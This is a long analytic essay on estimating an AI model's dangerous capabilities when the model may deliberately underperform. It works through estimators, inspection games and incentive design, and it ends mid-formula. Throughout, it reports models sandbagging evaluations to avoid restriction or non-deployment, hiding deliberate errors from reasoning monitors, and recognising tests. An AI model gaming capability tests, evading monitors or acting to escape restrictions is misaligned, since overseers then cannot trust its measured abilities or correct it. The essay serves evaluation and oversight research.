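# Estimating the capability of an AI model that knows the estimator

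## What is the game, and who plays it?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, governments and outside laboratories run these tests before a model's release, often in areas where high ability would be dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model scores above some threshold, its developer may add safeguards, restrict access or hold it back. A model can therefore change what happens to it by doing badly on purpose. Evaluators can adjust their estimates upwards to allow for this, but a capable model may have learned about the adjustment from published methods in its training data, or inferred it, and can then behave differently. Estimating ability therefore involves both statistics and game theory.

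### From test to estimate

The evaluator starts with a set of tasks, say multiple-choice questions or programming problems, and a rule for marking them. The share that the model gets right is its score, written x. A first attempt usually underestimates what the model can do, so evaluators try to elicit better performance by changing the prompts, supplying tools, allowing more time for reasoning or training the model briefly on similar tasks. They also pool several tests, because any single one is noisy and narrow. The simplest way is to average the scores. More elaborate methods assume that each AI model has one underlying level of ability and each test its own difficulty, and find the values that best fit all the scores. The result can be a single number. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, cites one such index, the ECI, on which Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 and Claude Fable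 5 at 161.

An estimator is a rule, fixed before the data arrive, that turns scores into an estimate of capability. Capability, written θ, is what the model can do when it is not holding back.

Evaluators know that their scores tend to fall short of θ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. OpenAI also corrects upward for refusals. Safety training has taught Astra to refuse some biology questions, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer and treats the result as a conservative upper bound. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this correction raises the score from 63.33% to 90.00%, which moves it above the 80% threshold taken from expert answers.

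This works because refusals are visible. On 60 questions, those percentages come to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors, and a deliberate error looks like any other error. If an evaluator also counted the 6 errors as correct, the upper bound would be 100%, as it would for every model on every test. Correcting for hidden underperformance requires a different method, based on a guess about how much of it there is.

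### One equation, two unknowns

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its capability. The amount by which it lowers its own score is the shading, s. Leaving luck aside,

x = θ − s.

The evaluator sees only x. A score of 60 fits a capability of 60 with no shading, 75 with 15 points of shading, or 90 with 30. All these pairs predict the same data, so no analysis of the score can distinguish them. Statisticians say that θ is not identified. Longer tests don't help, because they average out luck and only estimate θ − s more precisely. Pooling tests doesn't help either if the model shades by similar amounts on all of them. If it shades only on dangerous topics, the evaluator may notice that its biology scores lag behind its chemistry scores, but honest models are also better at some subjects than others. *Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that fake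 good behaviour under oversight, encounters the same difficulty in practice, because sandbagging is hard to detect when the model's true capability may be unknown.

Researchers can get around this only where they built the model's behaviour themselves. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) installs "locks" in three small models with freely available weights. Text in the prompt, such as a fixed password, switches each model between an honest condition and a sandbagging one. The weights stay the same, so θ does too, and the difference between the two scores is s. Someone without the password would see only one score and couldn't tell which condition produced it.

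Scores still carry some information. A model can hide ability far more easily than it can fake it, so x is roughly a floor for θ. A score well below chance can also expose a sandbagger. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows none of the answers would get about 25%, and it would need to know answers to score well below that. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from the tests that clinicians use to catch patients who feign impairment. But a sandbagger can avoid detection by scoring at chance, and small models seem to do this without trying. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot in which models told to underperform fell significantly below chance in none of 12 conditions.

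A Bayesian evaluator can still estimate θ by writing down beliefs about both unknowns before the test. Suppose the evaluator expects θ to be about 70, give or take 10, and s to be about m, also give or take 10. (Treating both as normal distributions lets s go slightly negative, which is harmless here.) With a precisely measured score, the best estimate of θ is then halfway between 70 and x + m. If x is 60, the estimate is 65 when m = 0, 70 when m = 10 and 75 when m = 20. Asking a thousand more questions would not change these estimates or the uncertainty of about 7 points around each. In a pooled model of this kind, m is the "bias term". The evaluator can't get it from the scores and has to set it using experience with earlier models, experiments like the one with the locks, or a judgement about what the model stands to gain.

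### The moves and the payoffs

Game theory applies to that last source because what the model stands to gain depends on what the evaluator does with the score. The evaluator moves first and chooses an estimator, aiming for an estimate close to θ. The model knows its own capability, at least roughly, and learns or guesses the estimator. It then picks s and takes the test, and the evaluator applies the estimator. In the version that worries people most, the model acts as if it wants a low estimate, because a high one could lead to retraining or restrictions. The analysis doesn't require that it actually have this goal.

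A player's best response is the behaviour that serves it best, given what it believes the other player does. For example, a model with a capability of 80 might face restrictions if its estimate exceeds 70. If shading has no downside for the model, it shades just enough to avoid them. At first the evaluator treats scores as accurate, and the model shades by 10. Then the evaluator learns that such models shade by 10 and starts adding 10 points to every score. The last column of the table shows what happens to an honest model with a capability of 60 under the same changes.

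| Correction | Does the model know it? | Shading | Score | Estimate (truth: 80) | Estimate for the honest model (truth: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 10 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 10 | no | 10 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 10 | yes | 20 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | yes | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The 10-point correction gives the right estimate for the sandbagger only while the model doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it underperforms by 20 points, and the corrected estimate is again 10 points too low. Raising the correction to 20 doesn't improve the sandbagger's estimate, and it makes the honest model look more capable than the sandbagger.

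A known correction doesn't always fail like this. The model in the table has a target and faces no penalty for shading. Suppose instead that it prefers lower estimates, and that each extra point of shading adds a larger penalty than the last, perhaps because the risk of getting caught rises. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the benefit nor the penalty of the next point of shading. The model then shades by the same amount whatever the constant is, so a well-chosen constant stays right after it becomes public. Whether a known correction works therefore depends heavily on the model's goals and the penalty for shading, and an evaluator may know little about either.

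Commitment means fixing an estimator in advance and keeping to it even if the data later make the evaluator want to change it. For example, an evaluator in the third row who sees a score of 60, and suspects that the model knows about the 10 points, will want to add 20. A model that expects this will shade by 30. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes this and responds, so an evaluator who moves first should judge each estimator by the behaviour it will provoke. An evaluator who knows nothing about the model's objective may prefer a minimax estimator, which has the smallest worst-case error.

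### The case for game theory in AI testing

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in general for treating tests this way in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. Their worked example is about a related question, whether a model will misbehave after release. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no sabotage, uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to plant security holes.

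The naive calculation starts with 50:50 odds that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of tasks whether or not it is being tested. Such an assistant would almost certainly sabotage at least one of 1,000 tests, so a clean record brings the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant may choose when to sabotage. If it can tell tests from real work, it will behave perfectly in every test, and a clean record will leave the odds at 50:50.

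If the assistant can't tell testing from deployment, it has to pick one rate of sabotage, p, for both. Suppose it gains nothing from honest work. It then maximises the chance of passing times the amount of sabotage it does afterwards, which is proportional to (1 − p)^1000 × p, and the best p is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten security holes in deployment. Testing in this case catches most misaligned assistants and limits sabotage by the rest. In an intermediate case, the assistant occasionally sees something that could only occur in real use. It may do best to behave well until that happens, in which case no number of extra tests will expose it.

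Kovařík and colleagues note in a footnote that an evaluator can establish lower bounds on a model's capability even if the model recognises every test, but not upper bounds, because the model may be sandbagging. Realistic tests should help here too. A model that can't tell a test from paid work has to do badly at both to look weak, so it has more to lose by sandbagging.

They present these models as illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. The 37% case does not show that enough tests will push the harm towards zero when a model can do damage that the tests don't recognise. They also argue against waiting for stronger evidence of scheming before worrying about it, because scheming might go unnoticed when it occurs and defences take time to build. This seems right, but if scheming leaves few traces, its absence is also hard to demonstrate.

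### Which strategist?

The model's developer can also act strategically, but usually to raise scores, because high scores help it sell the model. Kovařík and colleagues mention that some smartphones run software that boosts performance during common benchmarks. An AI developer can get a similar effect by training on material close to the test or by reporting the best of many runs. The right correction for this is to lower the estimate. If a developer has inflated a score by 10 points and an evaluator adds another 10 for sandbagging that didn't happen, the estimate ends up 20 points too high.

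On tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may want a low score rather than a high one, because a high score brings delay and expensive safeguards. The closest parallel is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode during the test.

Engineers did the scheming, not the cars that the regulator tested. Similarly, in an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, human researchers trained the models to underperform. Shading can also arise from selection alone, without any schemer. Kovařík and colleagues recall an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The population evolved to replicate fast except during those episodes. AI training could in principle do something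 similar if developers kept modifying the versions that scored high on a test for dangerous capabilities and left the low scorers as they were.

This limits what an evaluator can conclude from looking inside a model. Finding no plan to underperform in the model's reasoning rules out only one route to a low score, because such a plan may have existed earlier or been someone else's. This also means that "the model" should count as knowing the estimator if anything that shaped its behaviour was responding to the estimator, such as a developer who knew the evaluator's method.

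### Do models underperform on purpose?

AI models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could underperform selectively on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical essay on AI scheming research, points out that the prompt had instructed the model to give wrong answers. The result therefore gave evaluators little evidence about whether models are inclined to sandbag. The ability to do so appears to grow with general skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts asked models to hit particular accuracy levels on a general-knowledge exam. The models that were better at reasoning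 and following instructions sandbagged more readily.

Other experiments give the model a reason to do badly and leave the decision to it. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts one in which a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In a less clear case, Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an early-2025 model, after it had read that high biology scores would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers, began to suspect that its ethics were being tested, and submitted the correct ones.

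The kind of task also matters. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test were enough to lower performance in models that had not been trained to deceive. On programming tasks, however, models wrote that they would sandbag and then produced working code. Shading may be harder in some formats. If so, a single value of s for all tests would be a poor assumption.

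Current models are much better at hiding sandbagging. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when asked to. When the prompt also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

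Direct checks so far have not found today's models doing any of this unprompted. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, a grader model read 800 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous biological, chemical and hacking skills. It rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no cases either. Anthropic calls the transcript audit lightweight, and how much it rules out depends on how good the grader is. If the model sandbagged in 5% of the transcripts and the grader caught one in ten of those, it should have found about four. If the model sandbagged in 1%, the expected number is below one, so a clean result would be unsurprising. One of the monitors that OpenAI tried on Astra's multiple-choice answers caught almost nothing, and 800 clean transcripts from a grader like that would be very weak evidence.

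Broader surveys don't settle the question. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* and found risky behaviour at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%, but these rates cover seven kinds of behaviour, and only one is gaming evaluations. Newer models did far better, though the researchers suspect that some may be recognising the tests.

Other evidence supports that suspicion. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. OpenAI reports that, partly for that reason, Apollo did not count the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's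 newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own behavioural audit, in which tools that read the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report in which direction the awareness pushed those choices, or how far, so an evaluator can't yet turn the 43% into a value for s.

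## Is the model trying to cause error or to look weak?

An evaluator who can't measure shading may still be able to put an upper bound on it. Suppose the model can lower its score by at most c points, the evaluator knows c, and the test is long enough that luck doesn't matter. The model can't score above its capability, so the shading s satisfies 0 ≤ s ≤ c, and the capability θ lies between the observed score x and x + c.

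If the score is 40 and c is 30, the capability is between 40 and 70, whatever the model's goal and however much it knows about the evaluator's methods. An evaluator who is allowed to report a range can report that one. But a safety rule may require a single number, and the best number depends on the model's goal.

### A model that wants the evaluator to be wrong

Take a model that tries to make the error as large as possible, in either direction. The evaluator adds a correction, a, to every score, so

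error = (x + a) − θ = a − s.

The model knows a and picks s. If a is small, the model shades by the full c, making the estimate c − a too low, but if a is large, it doesn't shade and the estimate is a too high. The worst-case error is the larger of a and c − a, which is smallest when the two are equal, at a = c/2. The minimax estimator is therefore x + c/2, and its worst-case error is c/2. In the example, the estimate is 55, with an error of at most 15.

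A score of 40 can come from an honest model with a capability of 40, or from a model with a capability of 70 that deliberately lowered its score by 30. The evaluator sees the same score in both cases, so any formula that estimates capability from it will be off by at least 15 in one of them.

Against this estimator, shading by 0 and shading by c do equal damage. If the model always did the same one, an evaluator who noticed could correct for it exactly, so the model's equilibrium strategy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. A model that scores 40 is then equally likely to have a true capability of 40 or 70 (provided the evaluator had no strong prior view), and every estimate from 40 to 70 has an average error of 15. With any other odds the evaluator could do better. If the model shaded only 40% of the time, taking scores at face value would cut the average error to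 12. The evaluator could randomise too, but a fixed estimator does just as well when the penalty for an error grows at least in proportion to its size, as *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) explains.

### A model that wants a low estimate

Now suppose the model only wants a low estimate and has no penalty for shading. As long as higher scores lead to higher estimates, it will always shade by c. Its score x is then θ − c, so x + c equals its capability θ. With c = 30, a score of 40 means a capability of 70.

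Publishing this correction doesn't make it less accurate, because the model is already shading its score as much as it can. In the earlier example, the model could respond to corrections of 10 and then 20 points by shading more, because nothing limited how much it could hide. If shading is capped at 30 points, the model can't respond to a correction of 30 that way. A model with a capability of 80 can't score below 50, and adding 30 to that score gives an estimate of 80.

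Honest models pay for this. One that has a capability of 40 and scores 40 also gets an estimate of 70.

| Estimator | Estimate for a score of 40 | Error if the model is honest | Error if it shades by 30 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 0 | −30 | 30 |
| x + 15 | 55 | +15 | −15 | 15 |
| x + 30 | 70 | +30 | 0 | 30 |

Against the last estimator, a model trying to cause error would answer honestly, because the evaluator would then overrate it by 30.

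If some models shade fully and the rest are honest, x + c has a smaller average error than x + c/2 only when more than half of them shade. This comparison treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but they may not be when the capability is dangerous. If an underestimate is k times as bad per point as an overestimate, the minimax correction rises from c/2 to kc/(k + 1). With k = 3, c = 30 and a score of 40, the estimate is 62.5. This is 22.5 points too high if the model is honest and 7.5 points too low if it shaded fully, and the two errors are equally bad.

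### What happens as the cap grows

All of this needs a value for c, but experiments mostly supply lower bounds. For example, the 16-point drop when OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to underperform doesn't rule out shading of 50 points. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues found that a model or its handlers could shape scores arbitrarily, which suggests a large cap.

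On an open-ended scale, the worst-case error is c/2, so it grows without limit as c does. A test marked from 0 to 100 limits the error somewhat, because capability can't exceed 100. Once c reaches 60, a score of 40 is consistent with any capability from 40 to 100, so the best estimate is 70, with an error of up to 30. But a model that can hide everything can score 0, which is consistent with any capability on the scale. The evaluator's best estimate is then 50, with an error of up to 50, which is the same guarantee they would have without running the test.

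The estimator x + c fails too. It was exact because every low-seeking model shaded by the same amount. If they can all reach 0, a model with a capability of 20 shades by 20 and a model with a capability of 90 shades by 90. Both score 0, so no correction can separate them.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

A model that maximises the evaluator's error plays a zero-sum game, because each point of error is a gain for the model and an equal loss for the evaluator. A model that minimises the estimate plays a general-sum game, in which one player's gain doesn't have to be the other's loss. Its payoff doesn't depend on whether the estimate is correct. Under x + c, the evaluator makes no error, and the model has still done as well as it could.

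Statisticians have long used the zero-sum picture. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes estimation as a game between an experimenter, who picks a rule for turning data into decisions, and Nature, which picks the truth. The minimax rule is the experimenter's best choice if Nature is trying to maximize the expected loss. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly want this, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen. A model that sandbags arguably fits the role of opponent better than Nature does.

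Wald also explains why a minimax rule can still work after it is published. In some games, one player can keep the loss from rising above a level and the other can keep it from falling below that same level. If both play minimax strategies, neither gains by finding out the other's strategy. In the game above, that level is c/2. Other games have no such level. In Wald's example, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, so a player who finds out the other's number can beat it. An evaluator is in much the same position against a model that can shade without limit and only needs to get below a threshold.

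The c/2 guarantee doesn't depend on the model's motives, so it also holds in general-sum games, but there the error can be larger than necessary. If an evaluator correctly believes that the model always shades fully but still uses x + c/2, the estimate will be off by 15, when x + c would have been exact. Using x + c is riskier, because the estimate can be off by 30 if the evaluator is wrong about the shading.

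### Which game is the evaluator in?

Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly resemble the general-sum game, because a model that scores low faces fewer restrictions. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under evaluation and may be deactivated. The paper proves that a rational agent in this position will sandbag.

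Even then, the model may not be trying to get the lowest possible estimate. *Propensities Please* told a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get it modified, and instructed it to perform at a level that would not get it judged dangerous. It then gave the model harmless questions falsely labelled as part of such a test. It measured shading only on questions that the same model had answered correctly without the label, which slightly overstates shading because some of those correct answers will have been lucky. A model that follows those instructions only needs to score below a threshold, so it may shade by much less than c.

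Suppose a model faces restrictions if its estimated capability exceeds 70, and the evaluator estimates capability as x + 30, where x is the model's test score. A strategic model with a capability of 60 would get an estimate of 90 if it answered honestly, so it lowers its score by 20 to get an estimate of 70. A strategic model with a capability of 80 can't get its estimate below 80. The evaluator makes the right decision about both, although the first estimate is 10 points too high. But an honest model with a capability of 60 gets an estimate of 90 and restrictions it doesn't need, while an equally capable strategic model avoids them.

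The zero-sum assumption suits contests between people better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models per game, some that underperformed under certain conditions and others that were benign, and a blue team had to tell them apart. Such a red team benefits from either kind of mistake, because the blue team fails as much by accusing a benign model as by missing a sandbagger. Zero-sum analysis is also a reasonable fallback when an evaluator knows nothing about a model's goals, for roughly the reason Wald gave.

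### Missing nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem for decades, and game theorists have solved much of it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing in which the other player can influence the data.

A plant that handles nuclear material keeps accounts of it. An inspector starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock measured at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", would be zero if the operator were honest and the instruments were perfect. Real instruments have errors, so the inspector must decide how large a shortfall justifies an alarm.

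When there are several accounting periods, someone diverting material can also choose how much to take in each. A test for one big shortfall encourages them to take a little each time, while a test for steady small losses encourages them to take everything at once. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) assumes that the diverter needs a fixed critical amount in total and that less is worthless, and solves the problem by splitting it into two games.

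In the first game, the false-alarm rate, α, is fixed. The inspector wants to maximize the chance of detection and the diverter wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the inspector should add up the shortfalls from all the periods and raise an alarm if the total is above a threshold set by α. Spreading the theft differently across the periods doesn't change the total, so it doesn't help the diverter. Every stock count between the first and the last cancels out of the total, even though those counts look like useful evidence.

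The diverter, for their part, should take more when the measurements are noisier. If the errors in two periods are independent and the second has three times the variance of the first, the best split is a quarter and then three quarters. Against that split, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more than the simple total does, so the inspector has no reason to switch either. The chance of detection is

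Φ(1/σ − U(1 − α)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the total measurement error as a fraction of the critical amount, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and U is its inverse. For example, if σ is 0.4 and the inspector accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the chance of catching a diversion is 80%. At a false-alarm rate of 1% it falls to 57%.

This result is as simple as the x + c/2 result and, like it, still holds after it is published. It also depends on assumptions that may fail. When Avenhaus and Zamir made early detection matter and allowed the diverter to give up halfway, the equations became so complex that they could only be solved numerically.

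The bigger obstacle to using this method on AI models is that evaluators don't know what an honest model would score. An inspector has the plant's books to check, and the missing amount should be zero if the plant is honest. The method carries over best where researchers have an honest score from the same model to compare against, as in the experiments with password-locked models.

### Announcing the test in advance

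The second game, which is general-sum, determines the false-alarm rate and how often the inspected state cheats. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter from a textbook on data verification, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that in practice inspected parties nearly always comply.

If the two sides choose at the same time, however, full compliance can't be an equilibrium. An inspector who was sure the state would comply would never raise an alarm, because any alarm would be false, and the state could then divert material safely. In equilibrium, therefore, the state cheats with some small probability.

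Letting the inspector announce a strategy first can stop the cheating. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that the inspector can do this, but the inspected party can't openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised not to. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies this to an inspector who announces a false-alarm rate. A higher rate means a more sensitive test, so at a high enough rate cheating is no longer worthwhile.

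Suppose again that σ is 0.4 and the state gains 3 from an undetected diversion, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and loses 0.5 from a false alarm.

| Announced false-alarm rate | Chance of detecting a diversion | State's expected payoff from complying | State's expected payoff from diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | −0.005 | 0.72 |
| 3.5% | 75% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 80% | −0.025 | −0.21 |

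The inspector should announce 3.5%, the lowest rate at which the state gains nothing by cheating. The state is then indifferent between cheating and complying, but the inspector can still count on it to comply, because otherwise the inspector could announce a very slightly higher rate and make compliance strictly better. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains this for a general two-by-two game.

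Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected diversion, 0.5 from a detected one and 0.1 from a false alarm. The announcement cuts the inspector's expected loss from about 0.032 to 0.0035, because the state never diverts, whereas without the announcement it diverts about 5% of the time. The equilibrium false-alarm rate is 3.5% in both cases. The state's expected payoff is also the same, whereas in a zero-sum game any gain for the inspector would be an equal loss for the state.

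*Inspection Games* (1995), an early version of the chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, concludes that leadership applies naturally to inspection. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reports that various international safeguards systems use it. Leadership requires real commitment, because once the state complies, every alarm is false and the inspector would rather switch the test off. If the state expects that, it will cheat. When the strategy involves chance, von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify, so that the inspector discloses how likely an inspection is but not when it will happen. The deterrent lasts only as long as the inspections do. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a limited number of visits to use over a longer period, and the inspected party complies until the visits run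 out, then violates at every opportunity it still wants to take.

Deterrence can also fail because people recognise the inspector. Avenhaus calculates that a transport company should check passengers at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, and finds that Munich roughly did so. Yet the inspectors recovered only about half their cost, partly, he says, because habitual fare dodgers often spotted them in time. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use has a similar advantage.

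To deter sandbagging in this way, an AI evaluator would need some chance of detecting it and a penalty to impose. A correction such as x + c provides neither. The penalty would also have to be harsher than in the nuclear case, because a state loses almost nothing by complying, whereas a capable model that scores honestly gets the restrictions it wants to avoid. Let R be the model's loss from those restrictions, D the chance that the evaluator detects sandbagging, and P the model's total loss if that happens. Ignoring false alarms, honesty is the better choice only if D × P is greater than R. With a 10% chance of detection, P has to be more than ten times R. If the evaluator can only respond to sandbagging by imposing the same restrictions, P equals R, and sandbagging is the better choice unless detection is certain.

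## How much weight should a score get if the model can shift it?

An evaluator who can't punish sandbagging can still make it less rewarding. The estimators considered so far add a correction to the score, so each point that a model hides lowers its estimate by a full point. If the evaluator gives the score only half the weight and bases the other half on the usual capability of similar models, each hidden point lowers the estimate by half a point. If hiding has any downside for the model, it will then hide less. But the estimate also responds less to real differences in capability.

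Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight to give data that its subjects can manipulate. They consider websites that game search rankings and borrowers who polish their credit records, both to get a higher estimate. A sandbagging model underperforms to get a lower one, so adapting their framework requires changing a sign.

### Why shading grows with the weight

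The evaluator announces a rule of the form

estimate = βx + β₀,

where x is the score, β is the weight on it and β₀ is a constant, and wants the average squared error to be as small as possible. The model responds with a score of

x = η − mβγ.

Here η is the score the model would get if it held nothing back. With a single test, η can stand for capability, θ. The model's readiness to hide ability is γ, which is high if the model can hide it easily or has a lot to gain by doing so. The factor m is the same for all models and rises with the stakes and with how easy the test is to manipulate.

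The shading, mβγ, comes from a trade-off. Hiding s points lowers the estimate by βs. Suppose it also brings the model a penalty of s²/(2mγ), perhaps because big drops attract attention. The next point of shading then gains the model β and adds s/(mγ) to the penalty, and the model stops where these are equal, at s = mβγ. Doubling the weight β doubles the shading. The constant β₀ doesn't affect the shading, as in the earlier case of a rising penalty.

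### What a constant can't correct

Suppose capabilities average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and at full weight (β = 1) models shade their scores down by 20 points on average. If every model shades by exactly 20, the evaluator can add 20 to each score and get every capability right.

Now suppose the shading also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 and no relation to capability. A model with a capability of 70 that shades by 30 scores 40, and so does a model with a capability of 50 that shades by 10. Adding any constant to their scores gives both models the same estimate, although their capabilities differ by 20 points.

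A lower weight separates the two models again. At β = 0.59, they shade their scores by about 18 and 6, to 52 and 44. With the right constant, their estimates are about 62 and 58, which are still much too close together, but the evaluator can tell which model is stronger.

The right constant is the one that makes the average error zero:

β₀ = (1 − β) × average η + mβ² × average γ.

This takes care of average shading completely. If capability and γ are uncorrelated, the remaining loss is

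(1 − β)² Var(η) + m²β⁴ Var(γ).

The first term is the loss from pulling estimates towards the average, which understates real differences between models. The second is the loss from differences in shading. It contains β to the fourth power because β affects both how much models shade and how far the shaded score moves the estimate, and the loss squares the product of these two effects.

### Naive, fixed-point and committed weights

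Frankel and Kartik's numerical example sets m and both variances to 1 and the correlation to 0, so the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The example above is the same, except that one unit equals 10 points.

A naive evaluator fits the rule to scores from a time when nothing depended on them. No model shaded its score then, so x equals η and the fitted weight is 1. Once the rule is in use, models respond and the loss is 1, the same as if the evaluator ignored the test and gave every model the average. That loss assumes β₀ is set correctly, but a naive evaluator who saw no shading would set it to 0, so the estimates would also be 20 points too low on average.

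A more careful evaluator notices the problem, collects new scores and fits again. (This requires knowing the true capability of some models, such as the password-locked ones.) Fitting capability to scores produced under a weight of β gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the weights run 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, and settle where

β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β − 1 = 0.

The solution is about 0.68, with a loss of about 0.318. This is the fixed-point estimator, which best fits data from models that are responding to it.

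The Bayesian calculation at the start used the 0.5 weight from this sequence, which put the estimate halfway between the prior and the corrected score. It assumed that the spread of shading was fixed at 10 points. Models that learn the score gets half weight would shade only half as much, and a weight of 0.8 would then fit better.

An evaluator who can commit chooses β to minimise the loss itself, allowing for the response. Setting the derivative to zero gives

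2β³ + β − 1 = 0,

so β is about 0.59 and the loss about 0.289. The only difference from the fixed-point equation is the 2. Refitting counts the noise that shading adds to the scores but takes the amount of shading as given. The committed evaluator also counts the shading that a higher weight would provoke.

| Estimator | Weight, β | Average shading (points) | Weight that would best fit the resulting scores | Loss | Typical error (points) |
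|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 11.8 | 0.74 | 0.289 | 5.4 |
| Fixed-point | 0.68 | 13.6 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 5.6 |
| Naive, with the right constant | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

Frankel and Kartik show that, in their framework, lowering the weight somewhat from the fixed point always helps. At the fixed point, the weight already fits the scores as well as possible, so a tiny cut hardly worsens the fit. But the cut reduces shading roughly in proportion to its size, which makes the scores more informative. They prove that the best weight is below every positive fixed point.

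In this example, though, nearly all of the gain comes from responding to manipulation at all, and commitment improves the typical error by only about a quarter of a point. Misjudging the spread of shading can matter much more. If shading varies twice as much as the evaluator assumed, the 0.59 weight gives a loss of 0.65, when 0.46 was achievable.

### The temptation to refit

Once the scores are in, the evaluator who committed to a weight has a reason to break that commitment. Switching to 0.74, the weight that best fits the scores, would cut the loss from 0.289 to 0.258. The switch can't make the models shade their scores more, because they have already taken the test.

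If the models expect the switch, however, they will shade their scores as though the weight were 0.74, and the loss will be 0.370. The evaluator will then want a weight of 0.65, which the models can also foresee. The only weight at which neither side wants to change is 0.68, so an evaluator known for switching ends up with the loss at that fixed point, 0.318.

Keeping the commitment is harder when several evaluators test the same models. Frankel and Kartik make this point about colleges. Each college is too small to change how students prepare for a test, so it simply makes the best use it can of the scores, and together the colleges produce the fixed point. Testing laboratories could face the same problem unless they agree on a common rule.

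Refitting may not reach the fixed point. If shading varied three times as much in the example, the fitted weights would end up alternating indefinitely between about 0.87 and 0.13. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulate a similar case in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, with three manipulable behaviours. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the rule was still alternating between two sets of weights. Each had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, but above 1,000 when people responded. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of about 7 in both cases. They chose the parameters to make manipulation matter a lot, so the size of the gap means little, but it is worrying that an evaluator who checked only the fit would have seen nothing wrong.

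### Several tests at once

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the framework to several scores. Each test has its own weight, and a model may find some tests easier to distort than others. With the sign reversed, the score on test j is

xⱼ = ηⱼ − bⱼδⱼ,

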